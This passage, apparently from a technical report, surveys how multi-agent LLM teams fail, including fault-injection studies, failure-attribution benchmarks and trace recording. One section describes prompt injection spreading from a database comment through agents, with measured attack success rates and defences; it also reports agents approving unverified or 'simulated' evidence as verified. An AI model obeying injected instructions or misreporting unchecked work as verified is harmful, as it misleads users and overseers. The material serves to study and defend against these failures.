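Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Giving the agents explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect on failures. Adding a supervisor reduced oscillation, in which a team keeps switching between answers, but not the total number of failures. Going from three agents to seven made reasoning errors less common but did not significantly reduce failures overall.

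Retrieval had by far the largest effect. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several articles, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4% when the agents had access to supporting text. Without it, they answered from the question alone, so the result shows the effect of having sources at all, not how well any search method works.

On HotpotQA, teams with roles were right 67% to 76% of the time and teams without them 32% to 39%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding on roles, because one of the roles was an "evidence reader" with access to the supporting text. On ethical questions, where roles brought no such access, teams with them scored higher in some configurations and lower in others. This agrees with the earlier benchmark, in which a job title by itself didn't improve gpt-4o-mini's programs.

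For the sales team, the comparison suggests giving the editor the query result before giving it a more demanding title.

### Why the shares differ between studies

MAST's largest failure mode accounts for 15.7% of its labels, while Pitre and colleagues' largest category appears in 94.9% of failed runs. These percentages have different denominators. If every failed run contained two faults, repeated steps and incomplete verification, each fault would appear in 100% of the runs but account for 50% of the labels. MAST's percentages therefore add up to 100%, apart from rounding, while Pitre and colleagues' add up to 333% because the average failed run falls into more than three of their six categories.

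The two studies' categories also differ. An agent that ignores another agent's correction would count under misalignment in MAST, but under recovery in the newer study by Pitre and colleagues. The newer study's communication category is therefore small partly because its other categories include much of the interaction between agents.

The mix of failures also depends on the task. In the discussions, calculation errors appeared in 25.9% of the failed runs on financial questions and 2.7% of the other failed runs. Failures to handle unusual cases were concentrated in one of the coding tests. None of the discussions involved agents that work mainly through files or shared state, so the results don't apply directly to a LangGraph application.

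How an agent fails also depends on the model it runs on. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 traces from an agent that investigates computer outages and was run on three models.

| Model | Causes found, on average | Failure modes per failed run | Runs with lost history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
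| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

The strongest model failed less often, and its failed runs had fewer faults. Repeated steps, the most common failure mode in MAST, appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, because investigating an outage often means checking the same measurement again. Preventing repeated steps could therefore make this agent worse.

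Incorrect verification was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure, but elsewhere in the article they list it among the faults a system can recover from. They advise requiring an agent to produce outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before it may declare the job finished, and this advice holds in either case.

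In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to MAST results for CrewAI. They ran AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One on the same 200 web tasks with one small model and annotated 536 failures, 184 of them from CrewAI. They merged MAST's modes into four categories.

| Main fault | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An error or obstacle that the agents left unresolved | 203 | 37.9% |
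| A plan, action and result that don't fit together | 139 | 25.9% |
| A broken requirement | 125 | 23.3% |
| Repetition without progress | 69 | 12.9% |

These shares do add up to 100%, because each run has one main fault. They combine all three frameworks, so they don't show how often CrewAI's teams fail in each way. CrewAI failed on at least 92% of the tasks, but the other two failed nearly as often. These high failure rates probably have more to do with the difficulty of the tasks and the choice of model than with the frameworks.

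Choosing a main fault takes judgement, and the three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.62. A fourth annotator then reviewed every case. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges also disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure, even when given the same outputs and definitions. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), independent human raters couldn't reproduce the causes that a model had assigned to individual cases. A model judge may therefore be unreliable about why an answer failed, even if it agrees well with people about which answer is better.

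### From a label to a cause

In the sales report, the writer's omission could count as withheld information and the editor's approval as incomplete verification, but neither label shows which change would have prevented the error. Better instructions for the writer might have prevented it, or sending the researcher's note to the editor. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which also uses MAST, accordingly uses the labels to describe the failures that remain, not to explain what caused them.

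Pitre and colleagues found that teams that agreed too early were 2.79 times as likely to ignore a tool's result later as comparable teams that did not. Early agreement might lead agents to stop looking at evidence, but a hard question or a weak model could also produce both faults. The researchers state that the pattern doesn't establish causality.

Rerunning a failed task isn't a reliable way to test a fix. When Luan and colleagues restarted failed runs from the beginning, unchanged, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. Successes were even less stable, and when they reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. If a developer changes a prompt and the next run succeeds, the change may not be the reason.

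A team of agents can give a correct answer without fixing the original fault. One CrewAI team had to find out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and it failed because the web pages it extracted didn't contain the observations. On a rerun, it still didn't have them and based its answer of 30% on general historical patterns, which the benchmark accepted as correct.

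A better test holds the earlier part of the run fixed. Huang and colleagues restored a team to the point just before an error, corrected the faulty step and let the team continue. For comparison, they also continued from the same point with the error left in place. With MetaGPT on multiple-choice questions, 47.2% of the failed runs succeeded after a correction, compared with 1.0% without one. The correction also made a clear difference in three other configurations.

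In the remaining three, correcting the error had no clear effect. One of these was an AG2 team working on school maths, where 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when rerun with the error still in place and 49.4% succeeded after the correction. Many of the errors the annotators marked there probably didn't cause the failures.

The large gains may also reflect the strength of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the corrections and is stronger than the models most of the teams used. On a multiple-choice question, a corrected step from a stronger model may nearly supply the answer. The team's recovery would then be due as much to the new information as to the removal of the error.

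## Experiments that lose, damage or poison messages

To test whether an error had caused a failure, the MASIF researchers went back to just before the error and corrected the faulty step. In fault injection, researchers instead break one thing at a chosen point in a working team and compare the outcome with the same run left alone. They know what went wrong and where, so they don't have to infer it from a trace, as annotators do. But they also choose which faults occur and how often, so a developer can't use their failure rates to predict how often a team will fail in ordinary use.

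### One fault per run

Zhou and colleagues, whose categories of faulty message came up earlier, carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. The tasks involved an online shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum, software repairs and a simulated office. The agent teams ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, none of which is among the strongest current models.

The researchers built three AutoGen workflows. In the sequential one, a planner gives work to a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat workflow is the same chain, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor delegates to a single worker, checks the evidence the worker returns, and decides.

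A program between sender and receiver introduced the faults. It could interfere with a request for work, an observation from a tool, or the evidence that the worker handed over at the end. In the main experiment, each combination of task, workflow and model ran three times without a fault and three times with each of six faults, for a total of 18,900 runs. One fault lost the request. The other five affected the evidence, which arrived too late, out of date, altered, incomplete or not at all. A separate set of runs tested faults in observations.

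The fault took effect in 15,882 runs of the main experiment, and 80.2% of those runs failed, including some on tasks that the team couldn't do even without a fault.

### Why a damaged message is harder to notice

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued after the fault without rejecting the message, and then failed. Their records were complete enough to judge this for 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total. Of these, 1,722 were silent.

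| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Parts of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence in place of new | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost | 0% |
| Evidence too late | 0% |
| All faults | 20.7% |

If the evidence never arrives, the program waiting for it reaches a time limit or finds an empty value, and either can raise an error. A message with a piece missing doesn't trigger these errors, because it still arrives and parses. The receiving model can't compare it with the original, because the original was never in its context window. In the sales team, losing the whole note would leave the writer with no figures. If the note said "sales rose 4%, excluding the North" and only the second half went missing, the writer would have a complete statement and no reason to ask for more.

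The overall 20.7% depends on the mix of faults, since missing parts alone produced 69.6% of the silent failures. It also depends on what counts as success. In one forum task, the fault removed three required fields from the evidence, but the verifier accepted what was left and the team still gave the expected answer. The run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete, although a user might never have noticed anything wrong.

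That requirement helps to explain why the same fault affected software repair and shopping tasks so differently. In the flat workflow, missing parts made every software repair fail, while altered evidence made only 3.1% fail. On shopping tasks, altered evidence did more harm, with a failure rate of 99.6% compared with 53.0% for missing parts. The researchers point out that an action in the shop may have succeeded before the fault altered the evidence used to accept it.

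Agents that work alone have similar trouble with bad data. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five configurations of tool-using agents faced ten tests for each type of fault. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten tests when a tool call failed, depending on the type of fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned poor data.

AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), damages the replies that agents get from the model provider. Agents usually detected server errors and timeouts and tried again. Replies cut to 30% of their length did the most harm, and attempts to diagnose that fault were right only 4.3% of the time. Replies can be cut short when they reach their token limit or the connection drops. A developer who sees the result may well blame the model instead of the cut.

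Zhou and colleagues also disturbed the network itself in 3,600 runs to see which faults would reach the agents. In 36% of the runs, the agents' messages showed none of the tracked effects. The researchers recorded no case of corrupted packets leading an agent to accept altered content, presumably because network software detects and resends such packets. Altered messages are therefore more likely to come from the software that assembles, stores or looks up their content than from a bad connection.

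### A second path for the evidence

Under the faults in the main experiment, the flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. The flat workflow differs from the sequential one only by an extra connection, which carried a copy of the evidence taken before the fault. When the evidence on the main route disappeared, the deciding agent still had that copy, so the results don't show that flat teams are more robust than hierarchies.

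The results for different fault positions confirm this explanation. The flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential workflow's when the evidence was lost, and 42.3 points higher when it was altered. The workflows differed by less than one point when the fault hit a request or an observation, before there was any evidence to copy. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the evidence, which favoured the flat workflow, and a larger share of lost requests would have narrowed the gap.

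In the shop administration tasks, agents had another way to recover because they worked in a loop and could look at the same table again. The researchers examined 110 runs in which sequential and hierarchical teams on DeepSeek V4 Flash lost an observation. In 82 of them, a table reached the agents again, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which no table reached the agents again all failed. When the final evidence was lost instead, the loop had already ended, no agent called a tool again and every run failed.

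Changing the model helped much less than adding the connection. In a set of matched runs, switching between the three models fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat workflow fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. A model can't use evidence it never receives, though a stronger one might compensate for some damaged messages.

The extra connection barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones, even though the total failure rate fell from 94.6% to 32.1%. More than half of the flat workflow's remaining failures were silent. A spare copy is enough to replace a missing message, but if both copies arrive and one has been altered, the receiving agent or a program has to compare them and work out which is right.

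Agents also often fail to act on evidence of ordinary errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs with no injected faults. In 68 of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those 68. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

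### Protection and its limits

Zhou and colleagues tested two protections in a further 1,098 runs. One resends a lost request and ignores duplicates, so an action happens exactly once. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

Resending messages and checking evidence each handled faults that the other couldn't. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated, but helped little when evidence was damaged. Checking the evidence raised success from 55.6% to 100% when parts were missing, and from 50.0% to 100% when it referred to the wrong item. Using both methods gave 100% success under all five faults in this test.

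Protection can only restore a team to its normal level, and these perfect scores come from tasks that the teams could do reliably. On forum tasks, teams succeeded 77.8% of the time without any fault. When parts were missing, the evidence check raised success from 44.4% to the same 77.8%.

The check has to fetch new information from the source. If the sales team's note has lost its exclusion, rereading the stored note will return the same incomplete text, while a new database query could recover the exclusion. In another test, the researchers let the fault affect more and more of the routes evidence could take. This table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, with neither kind of protection and with both.

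| Where the evidence was corrupted | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First handover only | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
| First handover and the replacements | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
| Every route | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

In the last row, the agents had no sound evidence left, and no amount of checking could create any.

In one group of flat runs, every team finished its task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The check removed these errors without changing the success rate, so a developer who counted only successful runs would have seen no benefit. Without the check, however, a team whose agent had accepted incorrect evidence would have relied entirely on its spare route to finish the task.

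According to Wang and colleagues' annotations, returning to a LangGraph-style checkpoint just before the error would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored run would probably have repeated it. A model made these annotations from the traces, and nobody reran the teams to check them.

### When hierarchies did better

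Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about hierarchies. (They are not the group behind MASIF.) They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and comparing written answers.

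Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods of introducing errors) but still ranks hierarchical systems first.

"Hierarchical" refers to different designs in the two studies. One of Huang and colleagues' hierarchies is a debate in which two agents answer a question and a judge decides. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent that receives several versions of the answer. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor had one worker, so it received only one version. "Flat" also has different meanings, because one of Huang and colleagues' flat systems is the CAMEL pair, in which a single assistant produces the solution.

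The two studies also tested different faults on different kinds of task. Huang and colleagues gave their agents short problems that a healthy agent could solve from the question alone. In Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the evidence came from a website or a code repository, and an agent that hadn't received it couldn't reconstruct it by reasoning. Both results are consistent with the explanation that a team withstands a fault when the deciding agent has another source of correct information.

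Zhou and colleagues give better evidence for that explanation because they added one connection and left the rest of the chain unchanged. Huang and colleagues compared whole systems that differed in their prompts and number of agents. They also ran one of the linear systems and one of the flat ones only on programming, the task that faults damaged most, which may have widened the gap.

A hierarchy's resilience also depends on which agent is faulty. In the main experiment, the faulty agent in a hierarchy was a debater or a solver, never the judge. In a separate programming test, CAMEL scored 29.3 out of 100 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty AI user, the agent that gives the instructions. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. These differences are modest, but a faulty manager is probably more dangerous than a faulty worker, because every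 worker receives the manager's instructions.

Obvious mistakes did less harm than subtle ones in these tests, just as lost messages were easier to notice than damaged ones. Code with syntax errors lowered scores less than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three systems, raising the share of damaged lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the results, because other agents noticed the damage and asked for a correction. In one CAMEL conversation, the agent that fixed an injected error also fixed a mistake of its own that nobody had mentioned. However, agents that had found a bug accepted the same code once it included a comment that the bug had been corrected.

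Huang and colleagues then tried two repairs. One added a sentence or two to each agent's role description, allowing the agent to challenge the messages it received. The other added an inspector, an extra agent that read and corrected every message. The table shows how a linear team of analyst, coder and tester scored on programming problems.

| Condition | No repair | Challenges | Inspector | Both |
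|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with a faulty role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder's messages altered | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The two repairs together recovered nearly all the loss. Each programming problem states what the code must do, so an inspector can check a solution against the text it already has. An inspector without the source material, like the editor in the sales team, would have a harder job.

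### Faulty instructions and plans

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of fault, 15 in all, in three systems. MetaGPT wrote short programs, CAMEL's two agents shopped on a simulated website, and Table-Critic, which has a judge that sends wrong answers back for correction, answered questions about tables. Each score below is the percentage of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solved with one. The first score is for DeepSeek-V3 and the second is for GPT-5.

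| Fault | MetaGPT | CAMEL | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44 and 56 | Not tested | Above 89 on both |
| Two conflicting roles for one agent | 24 and 32 | 70 and 61 | 91 and 79 |
| An order to trust a colleague, whose work is then altered | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 71 and 6 |

In the last row, Table-Critic's judge was ordered to accept the answering agent's work without checking it. GPT-5 complied and let the errors through in nearly every failed case. DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, often protected the system by ignoring the order and checking anyway. A newer model that follows instructions more closely could therefore make a badly written role more harmful. Milder versions of this order are common in prompts, such as "rely on the researcher's figures" in the editor's role.

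When a message lost important details, MetaGPT still solved more than 90% of its tasks, because later agents could find the details in its shared message pool. CAMEL solved about 67%. MetaGPT also stayed above 93% when the researchers duplicated messages, sent them in circles or delivered them to the wrong agents. Ordinary code filtered these messages out before any model read them.

Jia and colleagues conclude that a loop with a critic is more robust than a straight pipeline. That is plausible, but each system did a different kind of task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the task. AgentChaos avoids this by running several systems on the same programming benchmark, HumanEval. The table gives the average drop in percentage points across the faults it tests.

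| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The pipeline lost at least twice as much as any other system on every model. The AgentChaos project page states that the ranking is identical across the four models, but its own figures show EvoMAC as the most robust of the four systems on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most fragile on the other three. The evidence supports avoiding a pipeline that can't return to earlier steps, but it doesn't show which alternative is best. Faults that affected every call from the model provider also removed most of the differences between designs, much as corruption on every route defeated the flat workflow.

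### When a message carries a hostile instruction

The faults so far were accidental or simulated accidents. An attacker can also damage a team's work, without access to its agents, by controlling something one of them reads. A language model receives instructions and data as text in the same context window and can't reliably tell them apart, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a document it was only asked to summarise. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

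In a team, the instruction can pass from one agent to another. Suppose a comment in the sales database contains an instruction for any reader to describe the year as a record. The researcher agent may copy the comment into its note, and the writer agent then receives it from a member of its own team. If the writer's role is to act on the researcher's notes, it has even less reason to suspect the comment. A filter on material from outside the company wouldn't catch the comment at this point, because it is now in an internal message.

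Frameworks pass on hostile text in different ways. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that CrewAI's workers accept a manager's task descriptions as legitimate, that LangGraph's state can carry hostile text to later steps, and that AutoGen's agents can spread it in conversation. These features also carry the team's useful information, so a developer can't simply turn them off.

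Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often hostile text made an agent act outside its permitted job. They built a team of six agents to analyse financial documents and prompted the agents to refuse unauthorised requests. They tried each of 14 types of attack 50 times. The team ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and they reported the highest attack success rate among the three.

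| How the text reached the agent | Prompts only | With four added defences |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 19% | 3.8% |
| Result from a tool | 43% | 4.6% |
| Message from another agent | 31% | 1.2% |
| By way of the coordinating agent | 28% | 3.4% |

The paper gives a combined success rate of 4.2% with all the defences, but the rates in the last column average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types. Both are much lower than the original 31%. Because the paper reports the worst result from three old models, the rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would comply.

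The defences work outside the prompt. Programs sign each message, record where its content came from, screen text entering and leaving every agent, limit each agent to the tools its job needs, and watch for unusual message patterns. According to Paul and Nandy, signing alone reduced successful attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is surprising, because if the researcher agent copied the hostile comment into a note, the note would still carry a valid signature. A record of the content's source would help more in that case, provided that the receiving program treated anything from an outside document as data.

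Limiting tools has a more predictable effect. A writer agent without email access can't send the sales figures to an outsider, whatever its context window contains. It can still write a misleading paragraph, so limiting tools reduces the damage but doesn't stop poisoned content from spreading. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection published in 2025, is unrelated to the CAMEL framework.

*ACIArena* (2026) tested the spread of hostile instructions with 1,356 cases in six multi-agent systems. It found that a team's resistance depended on role design and limits on how agents interact, as well as on topology. An extra connection that recovers lost evidence may also give a hostile instruction another route to the deciding agent.

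Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attempts, but a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it. They cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against the best defences. Their own low rates are therefore better treated as results against known attacks than as a forecast for adaptive ones.

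## Tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it

In the sales report, the editor approved the false figure, so a developer who reads the trace backwards from the result reaches the editor first. But the writer had left out the exclusion, and the developer had given the editor no source to check the draft against. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar run in which a program correctly found that the US presidents' birthplaces furthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. A later agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team's final answer included the mistake.

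Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a run to fail and the step where it made the decisive mistake. In an ordinary run, unlike a fault-injection experiment, a person or a model has to infer both from the trace.

### What makes a step decisive

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs in which human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs a fixed set of agents, and 126 from teams that AG2's CaptainAgent put together for each task. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

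*d* = min { *t* : the run succeeds after a correction at step *t* }.

In the sales team, correcting the writer's draft would have saved the report, so the writer is responsible. But the false figure also got through because the editor didn't have the researcher's note and couldn't notice the writer's mistake. The developer chose not to pass the note to the editor before the run began, so that choice isn't a step in the trace and can't be labeled as the failure, although changing it might be the better repair.

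The definition also fails when two errors would each have ruined the result. If the researcher had also queried the wrong year, restoring the exclusion would still have left a false report, so no single correction would count as decisive. Such cases may be common. In 34 of the 95 failed runs discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also led to the failure.

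Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule in their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the point at which failure became inevitable, given each agent's duties, and hold an agent responsible if it misses a mistake it was supposed to catch. If an editor had the researcher's note and orders to check every figure but missed the writer's mistake, the editor would be at fault in TraceElephant, while the writer would still be at fault in Who&When. People can disagree even when they apply the same rule. Before discussing their labels, TraceElephant's annotators reached an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect.

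### Scores on Who&When and its successors

Early results on Who&When were poor. Chen and colleagues report that, in the original tests, a model that read the whole log at once identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of runs and the right step in about 13%. The gap can be wider on long runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One runs but the right step in only 6.9%. So a judge (a model that reads the trace and assigns responsibility) can identify the right agent for the wrong reason.

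Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first links steps that belong together, such as a tool request and its result, and has a model identify where each step used earlier content. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and what later agents did with it, and picks the decisive one. In one run, a web agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, an assistant compared it with a second ranking at step 16, and the team answered at step 19 that five films appeared in both, when the correct answer was six. The missing film was in the retrieved table, so DeFA picked the comparison at step 16, as the human annotators had.

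The table gives results for one model, GLM-5.2, on all of Who&When and on 300 text runs from a successor, Who&When Pro.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Who&When: within three steps | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Repeated halving of the log | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
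| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DeFA found the exact step almost three times as often as a single reading of the log, but it came within three steps hardly more often. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may need only the single reading. However, three steps either way is a wide margin, because the median CaptainAgent run is about ten steps long.

Failures in longer runs remain difficult to trace. BLADE, which doesn't use the correct answer to the task, found the step that caused the failure in 54.0% of the CaptainAgent runs and 31.0% of the Magentic-One runs. Guo and colleagues also tested which information helped the judge. Including the dependencies between steps gave mixed results. Adding a check on whether each agent had used its source faithfully raised step accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. For the sales team, that means comparing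 the draft with the note, as well as recording that the writer received the note.

### Why injected errors are easier to find

The same method, a single reading of the log, found the step that caused the failure in 17.9% of runs on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro. The benchmarks differ in how the failures arose. According to its abstract, *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step and then injecting an error. *ReCast* (2026) adds that Who&When Pro includes only runs in which the injected error turned success into failure. The location of the error is therefore certain, but injected errors may not look like natural ones.

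Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the faulty step can be identified from its wording in two of the benchmark's systems. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and had it score each step without seeing the others. Using only the agents' written reasoning, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system and 95.2% of 3,276 runs of the other. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, reached 58.8% on the first system.

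In that system, the reasoning also stopped after the injected error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Scores for untrained judges, including Claude Sonnet 5, fell by at most nine points. On AFTraj, another benchmark, a word classifier found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively.

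Guo and colleagues found another leak in the Magentic-One runs of Who&When Pro, where the orchestrator's records revealed the injected step in 636 of 811 runs. They removed those records before testing. DeFA's 52.7% on natural failures is therefore a better indication of how well it would work in debugging than its 80.3% on injected failures.

Training a judge can still be worthwhile if the judge works on natural failures. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained on replayed and deliberately damaged runs, that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

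### Where errors enter and what could catch them

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, including where the fault began, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and which controls could have caught it. Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When. The researchers have no human agreement figures for these annotations, so the finer categories are tentative.

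In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. The fault began at the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs and earlier in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of all the failures, and invented facts or results started another 26%. In about a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the fault was present from the start because the manager had given its team a garbled or different task.

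Judges seem to be weakest on such early faults. With Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. An early planning mistake may leave no visible sign until a search fails many steps later.

Wang and colleagues also asked the annotator to list every control that would have had access to the evidence and could have changed the faulty information, and to name the most direct one.

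| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents didn't use | 74% | 11 |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rules for stalled runs and for stopping | 40% | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |

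The percentages describe opportunities to prevent failures, not failures that were prevented. In 29 of the original runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the faulty information. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

The study also casts doubt on some of Who&When's labels. A text search of the raw logs, which didn't rely on the annotator, found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of those 25, the label names an agent other than the orchestrator as the cause of the failure. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but a method scored against these labels gets no credit for finding the crash.

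### What a trace has to record

A transcript of the agents' messages often doesn't contain enough information to trace a failure. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone. In the sales team, for example, the editor's message "approved" would look the same whether or not the note was in the editor's context window.

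| Record | What it would settle in the sales team |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt of every model call | Whether the editor had the researcher's note |
| Each version of a message, as sent and as received | Whether the writer dropped the exclusion or the program cut it off |
| Raw tool results | Whether the query result showed that the North was missing |
| State before and after each step | Whether a later update replaced the correct note |
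| Failed calls and retries | Whether the draft came from a second attempt with a shorter prompt |
| Links between parent and child calls | Which request from a manager produced the draft |

TraceElephant contains complete prompts, tool logs and agent settings for 220 failed runs. Given all of this and the correct answer to the task, a judge that could look up parts of the trace named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. The models were older than those in the DeFA tests, but removing the inputs still made the step much harder to find.

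OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, records a run as spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call, and holds its start and end times and the identifier of the span that started it. The standard's conventions for generative AI give common names to model calls, agent runs, tool calls and details such as token counts, so one viewer can display traces from several frameworks. Recording prompts and responses is optional. In 2025, the conventions still had "development" status, so names could change between versions.

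Even a complete tree of spans can fail to show which agent's output reached which other agent. In a sequential crew, the researcher, writer and editor would normally appear side by side under the same run, so a developer would have to compare their prompts to trace how text passed between them.

By default, the frameworks record less than this. As of 2025, LangGraph sent traces of each step's inputs and outputs to LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service, only if the developer turned tracing on. CrewAI collected anonymous usage data by default, without prompts or task descriptions, and detailed traces needed a separate setting. Turning on a setting may not expose everything, since Orogat and colleagues had difficulty retrieving CrewAI's internal delegation prompts. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by running a small program between the agents and the model provider to copy every request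 and response, which required no changes to the agents. CrewAI's hidden prompts also have to reach a model, so the same method should capture them.

The MAESTRO test suite is built on OpenTelemetry but still needed separate recording code for different frameworks. In January 2026, MAESTRO reported that frameworks and model providers had no common standard for the recorded data, and that details such as the reason for a retry were often missing. A judge needs such details too. In some MAESTRO runs, one agent found the correct answer and another kept rejecting it until time ran out. A judge that saw only the text could count such a run as a success.

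### Variation between runs and the limits of replay

A developer can try to find the fault by comparing a failed run with a successful one. The MAESTRO researchers ran 12 example teams at least 20 times each to measure how similar repeated runs are. One measure divides the number of agent-to-agent links that two runs share by the number that occur in either. The other takes the longest series of calls that both runs contain in the same order and divides its length by that of the longer run.

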